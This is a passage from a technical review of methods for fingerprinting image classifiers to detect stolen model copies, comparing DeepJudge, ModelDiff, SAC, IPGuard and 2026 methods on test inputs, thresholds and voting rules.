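Output distances work across different architectures, but they require both networks to have the same classes, so DeepJudge's black-box distances did not work on the copy retrained on house numbers. Having the same number of classes is not enough, because JSD compares probabilities class by class. The stolen network that Park and colleagues retrained on handwritten digits still had ten outputs, but the output that had stood for "cat" now stood for a digit. RobD also fails, because a digit classifier cannot give the correct label for an altered photograph of a cat.

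Li and colleagues designed ModelDiff for this situation. They never compare one model's output directly with the other's. Instead, they measure how far apart a model's own outputs are for two inputs, repeat this for many pairs, and compare the resulting patterns. Each pair consists of an ordinary image x and an adversarial version x′. The measure is cosine distance, which is 0 if the two output lists have the same proportions and 1 if they put all their probability on different classes. For model f and n pairs, the results form a decision distance vector, or DDV:

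DDV(f) = ⟨v₁, v₂, …, vₙ⟩, where vᵢ = cosine distance between f(xᵢ) and f(xᵢ′)

A model with five classes and a model with a thousand both produce a list of n numbers, so the tester can compare the two lists. ModelDiff uses cosine similarity, which is 1 minus cosine distance. A higher score means the models are more alike.

Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with three models and three pairs of inputs. Model f has the vector ⟨0.9, 0.9, 0.1⟩, model g has ⟨0.9, 0.8, 0.1⟩ and model h has ⟨0.1, 0.9, 0.8⟩. The similarity is 0.998 between f and g, and 0.64 between f and h. A DDV contains no negative numbers, so even unrelated models usually score well above zero. The tester therefore has to judge a score against those of unrelated models.

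A DDV retains more detail than RobD, which reduces all the inputs to a single average. It shows which attacks moved the suspect model's output and how far. But it has a similar limitation, because it doesn't record the direction in which the output moved. An altered image of a cat that one model classifies as a dog and another as a horse can produce the same entry in both models' vectors.

To test ModelDiff, Li and colleagues began with two networks trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. They retrained them to recognise species of flower or breeds of dog, then pruned, compressed, distilled or extracted the results. This gave them 144 pairs in which one model was derived from the other. They compared each pair with 71 unrelated pairs and counted a success only if the true pair had the highest similarity. ModelDiff succeeded on 132 of the 144 (91.7%), including every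 pair that involved a change of task. It failed only on the 12 copies extracted into a different architecture. Li and colleagues point out that in this kind of theft the original is used only to label training data, so the process is almost the same as training a new model.

The ModelDiff paper also tests three simpler methods. Counting layers with identical weights found 28 of the 144 pairs. Matching labels on adversarial inputs, much as IPGuard does, found only 53, mainly because it could not handle the 72 pairs whose models perform different tasks. Comparing the activations of a late layer found 120, but this needs white-box access and a layer that both models share. ModelDiff itself pairs ordinary images with adversarial ones. On the 84 pairs that involved a single step of copying, its success rate fell to 61% of its normal level with ordinary images alone, and to 86% with adversarial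 images alone.

Li and colleagues then searched 20,000 Android apps and found 149 that contained models in a common mobile format. They selected 35 models whose inputs had the right dimensions and compared them with MobileNetV2, a popular public network. Models with "MobileNet" in their file names tended to have DDVs closer to MobileNetV2's, which is encouraging, but a file name is weak evidence that a model was derived from MobileNetV2. ModelDiff also can't compare models that take inputs of different dimensions or determine which of two similar models came first, so an owner would need dated records to establish the order.

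ModelDiff did worse when Luan and colleagues tested it on their own collection. It detected 11 of 12 copies made by transfer learning, but also flagged 28 of the 60 independent models. Black-box DeepJudge detected none of those copies and flagged only one independent model. Luan and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the two teams also evaluated ModelDiff differently. Li and colleagues' success rate depends on whether true copies rank above unrelated pairs, whereas Luan and colleagues required a decision on whether each suspect was a copy. That decision depends on a threshold, and a badly placed one can produce many false alarms even if the ranking is good.

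### SAC and correlations across many outputs

SAC, short for sample correlation, extends the comparison from chosen pairs to every possible pair of test inputs. Guan, Liang and He (2022), in *Are You Stealing My Model?*, reason that if the reference model gives two images similar outputs, a copy probably will too. They use ordinary photographs that the reference model gets wrong, or images assembled from pieces of several photographs. For each model they fill in a table C with n rows and n columns, where entry Cᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the model's outputs for images i and j. The distance between the models is the average gap between their tables:

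Distance = (1/n²) Σ |Cᵢⱼ(suspect) − Cᵢⱼ(reference)|

In the cat, dog and horse example, the reference model gives inputs 1 and 4 the same probabilities, so their similarity is 1. The similarity between these inputs is 0.91 in the near copy and 0.40 in the independent model. Over all 16 entries of the similarity matrix, the distance from the reference model is 0.14 for the near copy and 0.23 for the independent model. The calculation doesn't match classes between models, so it still works after a change of task.

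Guan and colleagues tested this by retraining stolen CIFAR-10 networks on ten classes from CIFAR-100. They report results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen copy looks closer to the reference model than a randomly chosen independent model does. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. SAC scored 1.00, whether the thief retrained every layer or only the last. IPGuard and the two other methods in the comparison could not produce a result, because they work only if the suspect has the original labels. *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition*, a 2024 follow-up, applies the same comparison of tables to face-recognition networks.

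SAC is less dependable if the suspect returns only labels. In that case, Guan and colleagues replace each label with an artificial list that gives most of the probability to that label and spreads the rest evenly. This worked for ordinary fine-tuning, pruning and extraction. For copies retrained on the CIFAR-100 classes, the AUC was 0.9 if only the last layer had changed and 0.0 if every layer had. An AUC of 0.0 means that every copy looked more distant than every independent model, which is worse than guessing. Guan and colleagues attribute the failure to larger changes in the network's features. That could explain why SAC failed to separate the two groups, but not why it ranked them in reverse.

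Godinot and colleagues compared ModelDiff, SAC and their own baseline using 100 queries for each suspect network. The table shows the share of copies each method detected while flagging at most 5% of unrelated pairs.

| How the copy was made | ModelDiff | SAC | Shared-mistake baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Extraction from probabilities | 59% | 81% | 78% |
| Extraction from labels | 14% | 59% | 46% |
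| Extraction from labels, with adversarial training | 16% | 100% | 92% |

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify adversarial examples correctly, so it should make a copy harder to detect. SAC's jump from 59% to 100% probably comes from differences between the test collections. Only Guan and colleagues' collection contained adversarially trained copies, and Godinot and colleagues found its copies and independent models unusually easy to separate. The other extraction rows also include Li and colleagues' harder collection.

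Godinot and colleagues found that ModelDiff and SAC both became less accurate when they raised the number of queries from 100 to 400. They suspect that with more queries, the patterns within any two models begin to look alike, even if the models are unrelated.

The baseline came close to SAC on every row, although it uses no table of correlations. Both methods use photographs that the reference model gets wrong, whereas ModelDiff uses adversarial examples. Godinot and colleagues also started IPGuard's adversarial examples from misclassified photographs, which raised its detection rate by about ten percentage points without changing how it compared the outputs. When one distance seems better than another, some of its advantage may therefore come from the test inputs.

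## How the test inputs are chosen

Two good classifiers agree on most ordinary photographs, even when neither is a copy of the other. If each labels 85% of a collection correctly, both are right, and therefore agree, on at least 70% of it. A tester who picks photographs at random therefore uses most of the queries on pictures that provide no information about copying. Most methods instead build inputs close to the reference model's decision boundary or just across it, where a copy and an independent model are more likely to give different answers.

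A copy should still classify such an input as the reference model does, even after fine-tuning or pruning, while an independent model should classify it differently. These requirements conflict. Fine-tuning moves the decision boundary a little, so an input that has barely crossed it may end up back on its original side. An input pushed far across will probably stay there, but the change may be large enough that independent models misclassify it too.

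### DeepJudge's black-box inputs

DeepJudge starts from photographs that the reference model classifies with high confidence. For each candidate, Chen and colleagues square the probabilities the model assigns to the classes and add up the squares. The picture of a horse described earlier, with 0.90 for horse, 0.06 for deer and 0.04 split among the other eight classes, scores about 0.81. A picture with equal probabilities for all ten classes would score 0.10. The highest-scoring photographs become the seeds. Chen and colleagues reason that the model has learned these pictures well, so they carry more of its distinctive features. An independent model will probably be confident about them too, and so be harder to fool with a small change.

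The next step turns each seed into an adversarial example by projected gradient descent (PGD). A program calculates, for each of the photograph's 3,072 pixel values, whether raising it slightly would increase or decrease the reference model's error. It then moves every value one small step in the direction that increases the error, and repeats the process from the new picture:

xₖ = Π[xₖ₋₁ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ₋₁, y))]

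Here xₖ is the picture after k steps, y is its true label and L is the model's error. ∇L is how steeply the error rises or falls with each pixel value, sign keeps only the direction, and α is the step size. If a pixel value has moved more than a fixed limit, ε, from where it started, the projection Π brings it back to that limit. For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues use ten steps and an ε of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

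The attack can produce any wrong label. It uses the reference model's weights and needs nothing from the suspect model, so the owner can prepare the inputs before suspecting any particular model. The test relies on the copy having kept enough of the reference model's decision boundary that the same changes also make it misclassify the inputs. This is easy to believe of a fine-tuned or pruned copy, but an extracted copy could only have learned the boundary's position from the probabilities it was trained on.

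### DeepJudge's white-box inputs

If the tester can read the suspect's activations, the inputs no longer need to cause a wrong label, and DeepJudge builds them differently. The owner first runs the training data through the reference model and records the highest activation each neuron reaches. For each neuron to be compared, the program picks a seed picture at random, calculates how each pixel value affects that neuron's activation, and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise it. The program stops when the activation passes a target based on the training maximum, or after 1,000 steps if it never does. Each success adds one picture to the test set, so a layer with 64 neurons yields at most 64 pictures.

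Most photographs keep a given neuron within its usual range, where two unrelated neurons can easily produce similar values. A picture that drives one neuron of the reference model beyond any value it produced in training should have nearly the same effect on the corresponding neuron in a copy. There is no particular reason to expect a response from the neuron in the same position in an unrelated network. This procedure has no equivalent of the limit ε, so Chen and colleagues rely on the step size to keep the picture reasonably close to its seed.

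Both procedures are fast compared with training a network. Starting from 1,000 seeds, PGD took 3.7 seconds for the CIFAR-10 classifier and just under four minutes for a much larger ImageNet network. The white-box procedure took 20 minutes for CIFAR-10 and 74 minutes for a speech-recognition network, the slowest case. Choosing a layer near the input instead of a deep one makes the white-box procedure about ten times faster, because the program computes fewer layers. The owner generates the inputs once and can reuse them on any number of suspects, unless a copier obtains them and trains against them.

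### How far to push an input

Chen and colleagues tried six ways of making adversarial examples for the CIFAR-10 classifier. The table gives the average RobD, the gap in accuracy on the altered photographs, for two kinds of copy and for independent models. A good set of inputs produces a low RobD for copies and a high RobD for independent models.

| How the inputs were made | Copies with every layer fine-tuned | Heavily pruned copies | Independent models |
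|---|---|---|---|
| CW attack (smallest change that works) | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| PGD, one third of the usual limit | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| PGD, usual limit | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| PGD, usual limit, ten times as many steps | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| FGSM (a single large step) | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| PGD, three times the usual limit | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

The CW attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, searches for the smallest change that fools the reference model, so the pictures it produces lie just past the boundary. Independent models labelled almost all of these pictures correctly, as the owner wants, but fine-tuning every layer of a copy also moved the boundary far enough to undo about nine in ten of the attacks. With the threshold that DeepJudge's usual procedure set for these inputs, 0.897, the average copy fine-tuned this way would have passed as independent on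 this distance. Only copies with just the last layer retrained were still fooled every time. CW is also about 100 times slower than PGD.

Tripling the PGD limit causes the opposite problem. Nearly every attack still works on the copies, but the independent models also get 43% of the pictures wrong. They also differ more from one another, which makes it harder to say what a normal distance is. The usual limit leaves a gap of 0.60 between heavily pruned copies and independent models, and none of the other settings leaves more than about 0.45.

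The row with extra steps shows why using the strongest attack can be a mistake. With more steps and the same limit, the copies recovered from almost twice as many attacks. The extra steps probably fit each change more closely to the reference model's exact weights, so less of its effect survives in a copy with altered weights.

There is no reason to expect 0.03 to suit other networks. Chen and colleagues use 0.1 for handwritten digits and 0.01 for ImageNet. To recalibrate the value for a new kind of model, an owner would have to fine-tune and prune some copies and train some independent models. This takes far longer than generating the inputs, which takes a few seconds.

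### IPGuard and conferrable examples

IPGuard, an earlier method, uses points near the boundary but not right on it because of this trade-off. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, it still failed to identify copies with every layer fine-tuned and pruned copies, even those that had lost only 20% of their weights. The share of matching labels dropped sharply for both kinds of copy.

Other teams have had very different results with IPGuard. Godinot and colleagues found that it detected every fine-tuned copy in their collection and 94% of the pruned ones. Yang and colleagues report an AUC of only 0.74 for fine-tuned copies, where 0.5 would be guessing. Longer or more aggressive fine-tuning moves the boundary farther, so test inputs that are far enough from it to detect one copy may be too close to detect another.

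In 2021, Nils Lukas, Yuxuan Zhang and Florian Kerschbaum searched for "conferrable" adversarial examples, which fool a model's copies but not independent models, instead of fixing a distance. The owner makes several copies and several independent models to guide the search. Chen and colleagues call this the closest work to DeepJudge and say that the method withstands fine-tuning, pruning and extraction, but not some forms of transfer learning and adversarial training. In *IrisFP*, Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that examples made to transfer to copies often transfer to independent models too, which leads to false claims.

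### Three methods from 2026

Guang Yang, Ziye Geng, Yihang Chen and Changqing Luo published three new ways of handling the trade-off in 2026. Like the method of Lukas and his co-authors, all three need example models to learn from.

The first method, AnaFP, tries to calculate the right distance for each photograph. Yang and colleagues take a picture that the reference model classifies confidently and use the CW attack to find the smallest change that alters its label. They then multiply that change by a stretch factor, τ, to push the picture farther past the boundary. The permitted range for τ is

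1 + 2e / (g · d) < τ < m / (2 · L · d)

where d is the size of the smallest change. The other quantities concern the raw scores that a network computes for the classes before converting them into probabilities. On the left, e is the most that a copier's modifications shift any raw score, and g is how quickly the new label's lead over the old one grows as the picture moves past the boundary. On the right, m is the smallest lead that any independent model gives the true label on the original picture, and L is the fastest rate at which an independent model's scores can change as the picture changes.

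The left side protects against fine-tuning. A modification could lower the new label's score by e and raise the old label's by e, so the new label needs a lead of more than 2e to stay on top. At stretch τ, its lead is roughly (τ − 1) · g · d. The right side protects independent developers. The change to the picture could lower an independent model's score for the true label by up to L · τ · d and raise another label's score by the same amount, so the original lead, m, must be larger than 2 · L · τ · d.

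As an invented example, let d = 0.5, e = 1, g = 8, m = 6 and L = 3. The lower limit is 1 + 2/4 = 1.5 and the upper limit is 6/3 = 2, so a stretch of 1.75 works. Suppose the owner then finds another independent model that leads by only 4 on this picture. The upper limit drops to 4/3, or about 1.33, which is below the lower limit, so no stretch is safe.

No owner can examine every possible copy and every possible independent model, so Yang and colleagues estimated the quantities in the formula from six of each. When they used cautious values for the independent models, close to the worst in the group, no photograph qualified. With median values, 56 qualified, and the AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.957. Even looser values gave 1,158 inputs but a lower AUC of 0.896. The formula is useful for deciding where to put an input, but with median values it no longer provides the guarantee it seems to offer, because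 about half of the independent models can have a smaller lead than the calculation assumes.

AnaFP gives some support to DeepJudge's preference for easy seeds. For the CIFAR-10 network, photographs on which the reference model had a large lead produced 57 usable inputs, those with a middling lead produced 3, and those with a small lead produced none.

Geng and colleagues' IrisFP places inputs close to all of the decision boundaries. A picture beside a single boundary might get 0.45 for deer and 0.40 for horse, a lead of 0.05 that a little fine-tuning could reverse. IrisFP alters a picture until the reference model gives one class 0.30 and each of the other nine about 0.08, which widens the lead to about 0.22 without moving the picture deep into any class's region. It then makes several slightly altered variants of each picture, aimed at randomly chosen classes, and the owner checks how a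 suspect model labels the whole group. To choose which groups to use, the owner tests them on nine known copies and nine independent models, keeps the 40 that best distinguish the copies from the independent models, and sets a threshold for each.

The idea about boundaries does not seem to account for most of the improvement. Geng and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on CIFAR-10, where the specially placed pictures alone had an AUC of 0.691, hardly better than IPGuard's 0.675. Selecting only the best pictures raised it to 0.748, adding grouping raised it to 0.812, and adding separate thresholds raised it to 0.893. Selection and thresholds both require known copies and known independent models, and an owner could apply them to almost any kind of input.

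*LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) pairs each input with a small scoring rule instead of relying on boundaries. The rule multiplies every number in a model's output by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A training program adjusts the input and the weights together so that known copies score close to 1 and known independent models close to 0. The owner makes 100 such pairs and averages their scores for the suspect model. Because the method doesn't depend on classes, it also works for networks that predict a quantity or generate data.

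The test inputs may end up working only on the example models used to choose them. Training more examples would help, but it takes a lot of computation. LiteGuard, the method developed by Yang and colleagues, instead uses checkpoints, which are states of a network saved partway through its training and require almost no extra computation. In the main tests, it used only the reference model, one independent model and the checkpoints of both, and reached an AUC of 0.936 on CIFAR-100. MetaV, an earlier method of the same type, reached 0.676 with one model on each side and no checkpoints. On a task of predicting molecular properties, LiteGuard with five trained models on each side did about as well as MetaV with thirty.

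The next table compares the three methods on networks trained on CIFAR-100. ADV-TRA, a 2024 method, tests a network with a chain of adversarial examples that crosses several decision boundaries. The shared-mistake baseline is Godinot and colleagues' simple test, which uses unaltered photographs. All figures are AUCs.

| | Tests of AnaFP | Tests of IrisFP | Tests of LiteGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, all copies | 0.893 | 0.916 | 0.936 |
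| IPGuard, all copies | 0.725 | 0.654 | 0.708 |
| Shared-mistake baseline, all copies | 0.802 | 0.785 | not tested |
| New method, distilled copies only | 0.596 | 0.927 | 0.786 |
| ADV-TRA, distilled copies only | 0.561 | 0.899 | 0.816 |

IrisFP scores much higher than AnaFP on distilled copies, which learn from the reference model's answers, but most of the difference must come from the copies that each set of tests used. ADV-TRA's scores on distilled copies vary just as widely, from 0.561 to 0.899, even though the method is the same in each column. The group did not run its three methods against one another on the same models, so there is no good way to rank them.

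Even the methods with better average scores can make many errors. At one setting reported by Yang and colleagues, AnaFP caught 80% of the distilled copies of the CIFAR-10 network but wrongly flagged 22% of the independent models. It did better than the other methods they tried, but a match at this setting is not enough evidence to accuse a competitor of copying.

### Photographs the reference model gets wrong

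Godinot and colleagues' shared-mistake baseline needs only ordinary photographs that the reference model mislabels, not example copies of the model or altered pictures. Yang and colleagues found that preparing these inputs for a ResNet-18 took 20 seconds, compared with 33 minutes for AnaFP's inputs.

The baseline also comes with a proof, which is unusual in this field, although it covers only a simple case. If the suspect is an exact duplicate, it makes all of the reference model's mistakes, and the test always flags it. If it is any other model, the chance that a single query clears it is at least

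(disagreement − suspect's error rate) / reference model's error rate

where disagreement is the share of all photographs that the two models label differently. Suppose both models are 85% accurate and they disagree on 20% of photographs. The chance of clearing the suspect is then at least (0.20 − 0.15) / 0.15, or one third.

For example, suppose the reference model and the suspect each get 150 of 1,000 photographs wrong, and they disagree on 200. When they disagree and the reference model is right, the suspect must be wrong, which can happen at most 150 times. So at least 50 of the disagreements are among the reference model's 150 mistakes. A photograph picked at random from those mistakes therefore has at least a one-in-three chance of clearing the suspect, compared with 20% for one picked from all 1,000.

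One third is a cautious figure, and the real chance of clearing this suspect is at least two thirds. The two models make equally many mistakes, so the number of photographs that only the suspect gets wrong equals the number that only the reference model gets wrong. At most 100 of the 200 disagreements can therefore be on photographs the reference model gets right, which leaves at least 100 among its 150 mistakes.

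The difference matters when the owner sends many photographs and takes a majority vote. If each query cleared an innocent model only a third of the time, the vote would usually identify it as a copy, and more queries would make that error more likely. If each query cleared it two thirds of the time, a vote over 100 randomly chosen mistakes would clear it more than 99.9% of the time.

However, the guarantee does not cover detecting copies that someone has fine-tuned, pruned or extracted, which are the kinds an owner is likely to encounter. It also depends on how often independent models disagree with the reference model, which the owner can only estimate. If the two models above disagreed on 10% of photographs instead of 20%, the formula would give a negative number, and there would be no guarantee.

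The evidence for modified copies comes from experiments. The table shows the share of copies that Godinot and colleagues detected with 100 queries while flagging at most 5% of unrelated pairs as copies. Quantised copies store their weights at lower precision.

| How the copy was made | Random photographs | IPGuard's near-boundary inputs | Photographs the reference model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
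| Quantisation | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning | 71% | 94% | 91% |
| Extraction from probabilities | 46% | 64% | 78% |
| Extraction from labels | 7% | 12% | 46% |
| Extraction from labels, with adversarial training | 6% | 2% | 92% |

Random photographs do worst in almost every case, so the choice of inputs matters. But ordinary inputs that the original model misclassifies work as well as IPGuard's inputs on copies that kept the original weights, and much better on extracted copies.

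### Does the baseline make careful inputs unnecessary?

Godinot and colleagues mostly blame the benchmarks, the standard collections of copies and unrelated models that researchers use to compare methods. Every method they tried, even one that used random photographs as test inputs, caught all the exact duplicates and fine-tuned copies. A collection like that can't be used to distinguish a good method from a mediocre one. They found that SAC's collection was easy because there was a clear gap between copies and unrelated models in how often they repeated the reference model's mistakes, so any test based on shared mistakes would do well on it. The two groups overlapped much more in ModelDiff's collection.

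The 2026 tests seem to support this. On CIFAR-10, the baseline's AUC was 0.723 in Yang and colleagues' tests and 0.710 in Geng and colleagues' tests with a ResNet-18, far behind the new methods. Adversarial training greatly reduced the baseline's ability to detect copies. Geng and colleagues report an AUC of 0.221 for adversarially trained copies of the CIFAR-100 network, which means that most of these copies shared fewer mistakes with the reference model than independent models did. IrisFP scored 0.758 on the same copies.

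One reason to be careful with these figures is that they come from researchers promoting rival methods. Geng and colleagues also describe the baseline as making adversarial examples out of misclassified photographs, whereas Godinot and colleagues leave the photographs unaltered, so the two groups may not have tested the same method. More importantly, AnaFP and IrisFP learned from known copies and independent models, which the baseline did not have. An owner with such a collection could use it to select the mistakes that copies tend to keep and independent models tend not to share. Neither paper tries this, so we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from building special inputs.

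The same experiments are evidence against the older idea that an input near the boundary is enough. The two papers compare the baseline with IPGuard on 15 combinations of network and data, and the baseline has the higher AUC in 14. If an owner has no example models, inputs that the reference model gets wrong look like the better starting point.

An accurate network supplies few mistakes to use as test inputs. Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier would supply about 1,500 from 10,000 labelled photographs, but their digit classifier, which is 98.5% accurate, would supply only 150 from the same number of images. The images should not come from the training set, where a well-trained network may make hardly any mistakes. Some apparent mistakes will also be errors in the collection's labels. If a picture of a dog is labelled "cat", every competent network will get it "wrong" in the same way,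 so the owner should remove such pictures before treating a match as evidence of copying.

These results don't show how good DeepJudge's own inputs are. Godinot and colleagues list DeepJudge among the methods that use adversarial examples, but they rebuilt and tested only ModelDiff, SAC, IPGuard and ZestOfLIME. IPGuard's weakness may not apply to DeepJudge, since PGD pushes pictures farther past the boundary, and the calibration on CIFAR-10 showed how much that helps. It would be easy to compare DeepJudge's altered photographs with unaltered ones that the original model misclassifies, using the same suspect models and the same number of queries.

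## How a threshold turns distances into a verdict

Testing a suspect model produces several distances, which the tester must then interpret. Suppose the RobD between a CIFAR-10 classifier and a suspect is 0.70. Chen and colleagues found an average of about 0.92 for independent models and 0.19 for copies with every layer fine-tuned, so 0.70 is lower than usual for an independent model but much higher than usual for such a copy. The tester has to decide how low a distance must be to indicate copying, and what to do when one distance indicates copying and another doesn't.

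### DeepJudge's rule

Chen and colleagues work out each threshold from control models. For CIFAR-10 they trained 24 of these, 12 on the same photographs as the reference model and 12 on the other half of the collection. They measure each control's distance from the reference model, then use a one-tailed t-test, a standard method for small samples, to calculate a lower bound at the 99% confidence level. Multiplying the bound by a factor, α, gives the threshold:

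threshold = α × lower bound

Each threshold is a lower bound multiplied by a factor, which is 0.9 for the two black-box distances and 0.6 for the four white-box ones. A suspect's distance counts as a vote for "copy" if it is at or below the threshold. The published RobD threshold for CIFAR-10 is 0.816, so the lower bound must have been about 0.816 / 0.9 = 0.907.

Chen and colleagues chose the two factors by experiment and had limited room for other choices. Networks extracted with CIFAR-100 photographs had an average RobD of 0.715, so a factor below about 0.79 would have put the average extracted network above the threshold. The white-box distances usually leave more room, but for the handwritten-digit classifier, copies that had their last layer reset and every layer retrained had an average LOD of 0.97, just under the threshold of 1.03. A factor of 0.55 would have put that average above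 the threshold, although the other three white-box distances would still have identified the average copy.

Under Chen and colleagues' formula, lowering the factor α leads to fewer false positives (independent models classified as copies) and more missed copies. Lowering α to 0.7, for example, would reduce the RobD threshold to 0.635, so fewer suspects of any kind would fall below it. Chen and colleagues write the opposite, that false positives increase as α decreases, in both the version they posted in December 2021 and the conference version. Their results are unaffected because the published thresholds follow the formula. But an owner who trusted that sentence and raised α to protect innocent developers would accuse more of them.

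### What the 99% refers to

The published figures suggest that the 99% bound applies to the average of all independent models, so 99% of those models need not lie above it.

The RobD of the first 12 controls averaged 0.920, with a standard deviation of 0.021. The other 12 averaged 0.926, with a standard deviation of 0.030. Together, the 24 have an average of 0.923 and a standard deviation of about 0.026. For a sample of this size, the t-test multiplier for a one-tailed 99% bound is 2.5. There are two bounds a tester could calculate from these numbers:

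bound on the average of independent models = 0.923 − 2.5 × 0.026 / √24 ≈ 0.910

bound on one new independent model = 0.923 − 2.5 × 0.026 × √(1 + 1/24) ≈ 0.86

The published threshold implies a bound of 0.907, which is close to the bound calculated for the average and far from the one for one new model. The small gap could come from rounding or from a detail of the t-test. For JSD, the same calculation gives 0.599 for the average and 0.560 for one new model, and the published threshold implies a bound of 0.597. This is a reconstruction from the table of results, since Chen and colleagues don't print the bounds, but it fits both distances well.

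A tester needs the second bound, because the suspect is a single model. If RobD values follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of independent models would fall below 0.907 by chance. More controls wouldn't help, because the first bound approaches the average as controls are added, and about half of all independent models are below the average.

In practice, the factor of 0.9 makes up for this. It lowers the threshold to 0.816, about four standard deviations below the average control and lower than the 0.86 bound for a new model. Applying the factor to the 0.86 bound would give a threshold of about 0.77 and change none of the CIFAR-10 verdicts. The average extracted copy, at 0.715, would still be below the threshold, and the controls well above it. But the protection for independent models comes from this factor, which Chen and colleagues chose by trial, so a court can't infer from the 99%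 confidence level how often the test would wrongly flag an innocent developer's model.

Lowering the threshold by a fixed percentage also ignores how much the controls vary. This is why many copies passed as independent when tested with CW inputs, which are changed just enough to fool the model. The controls' RobD had a standard deviation of 0.003 or less, but multiplying by 0.9 still lowered the threshold to 0.897. The average heavily pruned copy scored above that threshold, even though it was about 20 standard deviations below the average control.

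Judging by these averages, CW inputs separated copies from independent models fairly well, and the threshold was in the wrong place, although Chen and colleagues conclude that the inputs fail to distinguish the two groups. A threshold of 0.98 would have caught the average copy of every kind. That doesn't make CW the better choice, because the controls were all so similar that an independent model of a different design might well score below 0.98. Still, a margin based on the spread of the controls would have made better use of the data than a flat 10%.

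### Counting the votes

DeepJudge classifies a suspect as a copy if more than half of the available distances vote "copy", so a tie means the suspect is not classified as a copy. With only RobD and JSD available, both have to vote "copy". With the four white-box distances, the tester needs three votes, and with all six distances, four.

Having several votes should reduce false alarms, but how much depends on how correlated their errors are. Suppose each of the four white-box distances wrongly flags 10% of independent models. If their errors were unrelated, at least three would flag the same independent model only about 0.4% of the time. If the four distances always agreed, the vote would wrongly flag 10% of independent models, no better than a single distance.

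DeepJudge's six distances form three closely related pairs. NOD and LOD both measure the size of gaps between activations, LAD is the average of NAD over a layer, and RobD and JSD both use the outputs for the same altered photographs. Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of CIFAR-10 copy that a thief had trained further to escape detection. In all three cases, both distances in each pair gave the same vote, and the copy got four votes out of six, the smallest possible majority.

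One of these results also depends on which distances the tester counts. The thief had fine-tuned the copy on the white-box test inputs, which pushed NOD and LOD above their thresholds but left NAD and LAD below theirs. The white-box distances alone give a 2–2 tie, so the verdict is "not a copy". Adding the two black-box distances makes the count 4–2 and changes the verdict to "copy". A tester who can read a model's activations can normally see its outputs too, so it would be sensible to decide beforehand to count all six distances whenever they are available.

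Less access to the suspect can also change the verdict from "not a copy" to "copy". DeepJudge cleared the extracted CIFAR-10 networks that had only 40% accuracy because the vote was tied, with RobD for "copy" and JSD against. If the suspect's owner had returned only labels, JSD could not have been computed, because it needs probabilities. RobD's single vote would then have been enough to classify the same networks as copies.

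Chen and colleagues describe voting as the most straightforward rule and expect others to develop better ones. One improvement would be to give each pair of related distances a single vote. Another would be to require at least two unrelated distances before reaching a verdict, which would avoid the problem with labels.

### Suspects close to the threshold

Those poorly extracted networks had an average JSD of 0.541, just above the threshold of 0.537. The JSD varied between repeated extractions by the same method, with a standard deviation of 0.015, so chance would have put some networks above the threshold and others below it. If the distances follow a bell curve, about four in ten would have been below, and DeepJudge would have classified those as copies.

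JSDs just above and just below the threshold are almost equally strong evidence of copying. A JSD of 0.541 is about 3.5 standard deviations below the control average, and 0.537 is about 3.7 below. Yet a vote counts the first as no evidence and the second as full evidence. It also counts 0.537 the same as 0.002, the average JSD of copies with only the last layer retrained.

The choice of test pictures also adds some noise. Suppose a suspect would label 82% of all possible altered photographs correctly, and the reference model none of them. The suspect's true RobD is then 0.82, just above the threshold of 0.816. With 1,000 test pictures, the measured value has a standard deviation of about 0.012, so a second batch made in the same way could easily give 0.81 and reverse the vote. An owner might keep making new batches until one gives the desired answer. The tester could prevent this by fixing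 the number of batches in advance and averaging the results.

Suspects within some margin of the threshold should get a third verdict, "inconclusive". The margin should be at least as wide as the variation between batches. DeepJudge would need little modification because it already outputs the distances along with the verdict. In a dispute, the distances are more informative than the "yes" or "no", especially when reported next to those for every control.

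### Choosing the control models

A threshold based on controls is reliable only if the controls resemble the independent models that an owner might accuse. Chen and colleagues gave all their controls the reference model's architecture and trained them with the same procedure and settings. The two groups of CIFAR-10 controls had average accuracies of 84.2% and 84.9%, compared with 84.8% for the reference model. The standard deviation of 0.026 therefore measures how much RobD varies when the same training is repeated with new random initial weights or another half of the same dataset. A competitor's model would probably differ in design, training data, training method and accuracy.

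Sun and colleagues define an individually trained model as one that differs from the original in at least one of its starting weights, training settings, architecture or data. They write that the models a tester has to consider depend on the method and on the protection the owner wants. This leaves a lot of discretion. Godinot and colleagues note that in some comparisons the unrelated models were trained on a completely different dataset. Such models are likely to be far from the reference model, so thresholds based on them will label models as copies too readily.

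Weak models are a particular problem for DeepJudge's black-box test. Imagine a useless network that gives each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a probability of 0.10 for every picture. It gets about 10% of the altered photographs right, so its RobD is around 0.10. If the reference model puts all its probability on one class, the JSD between the two is

½ [ln(1/0.55) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.55) + 0.9 ln(0.1/0.05)] ≈ 0.53

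If the reference model is less certain, the JSD is even lower. Both distances are below their thresholds (0.816 and 0.537), so DeepJudge would classify this network as a copy, even though it contains no information about the reference model or anything else.

A network like that is unlikely to be the subject of a lawsuit, but more useful networks can have part of the same problem. Suppose an independent model always gives the right label, but assigns it a probability of only 0.50 and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. If the reference model gives 0.90 to a wrong class and spreads the rest evenly, the JSD is about 0.44, which is a vote for "copy". RobD still distinguishes the independent model from a copy, because that model labels every picture correctly. A model with both low confidence and fairly low accuracy might look like a copy on both distances.

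It is unclear how inaccurate an independent model would have to be to fail the test. The seeds are easy pictures, and the controls got about 92% of the altered versions right, though their overall accuracy was about 85%, so a slightly weaker independent model would probably still pass. The tester could find out by training some controls on fewer photographs or stopping their training early. Stopping early takes almost no extra effort, and checkpoints like those Yang and colleagues use to train LiteGuard could serve as the weak controls.

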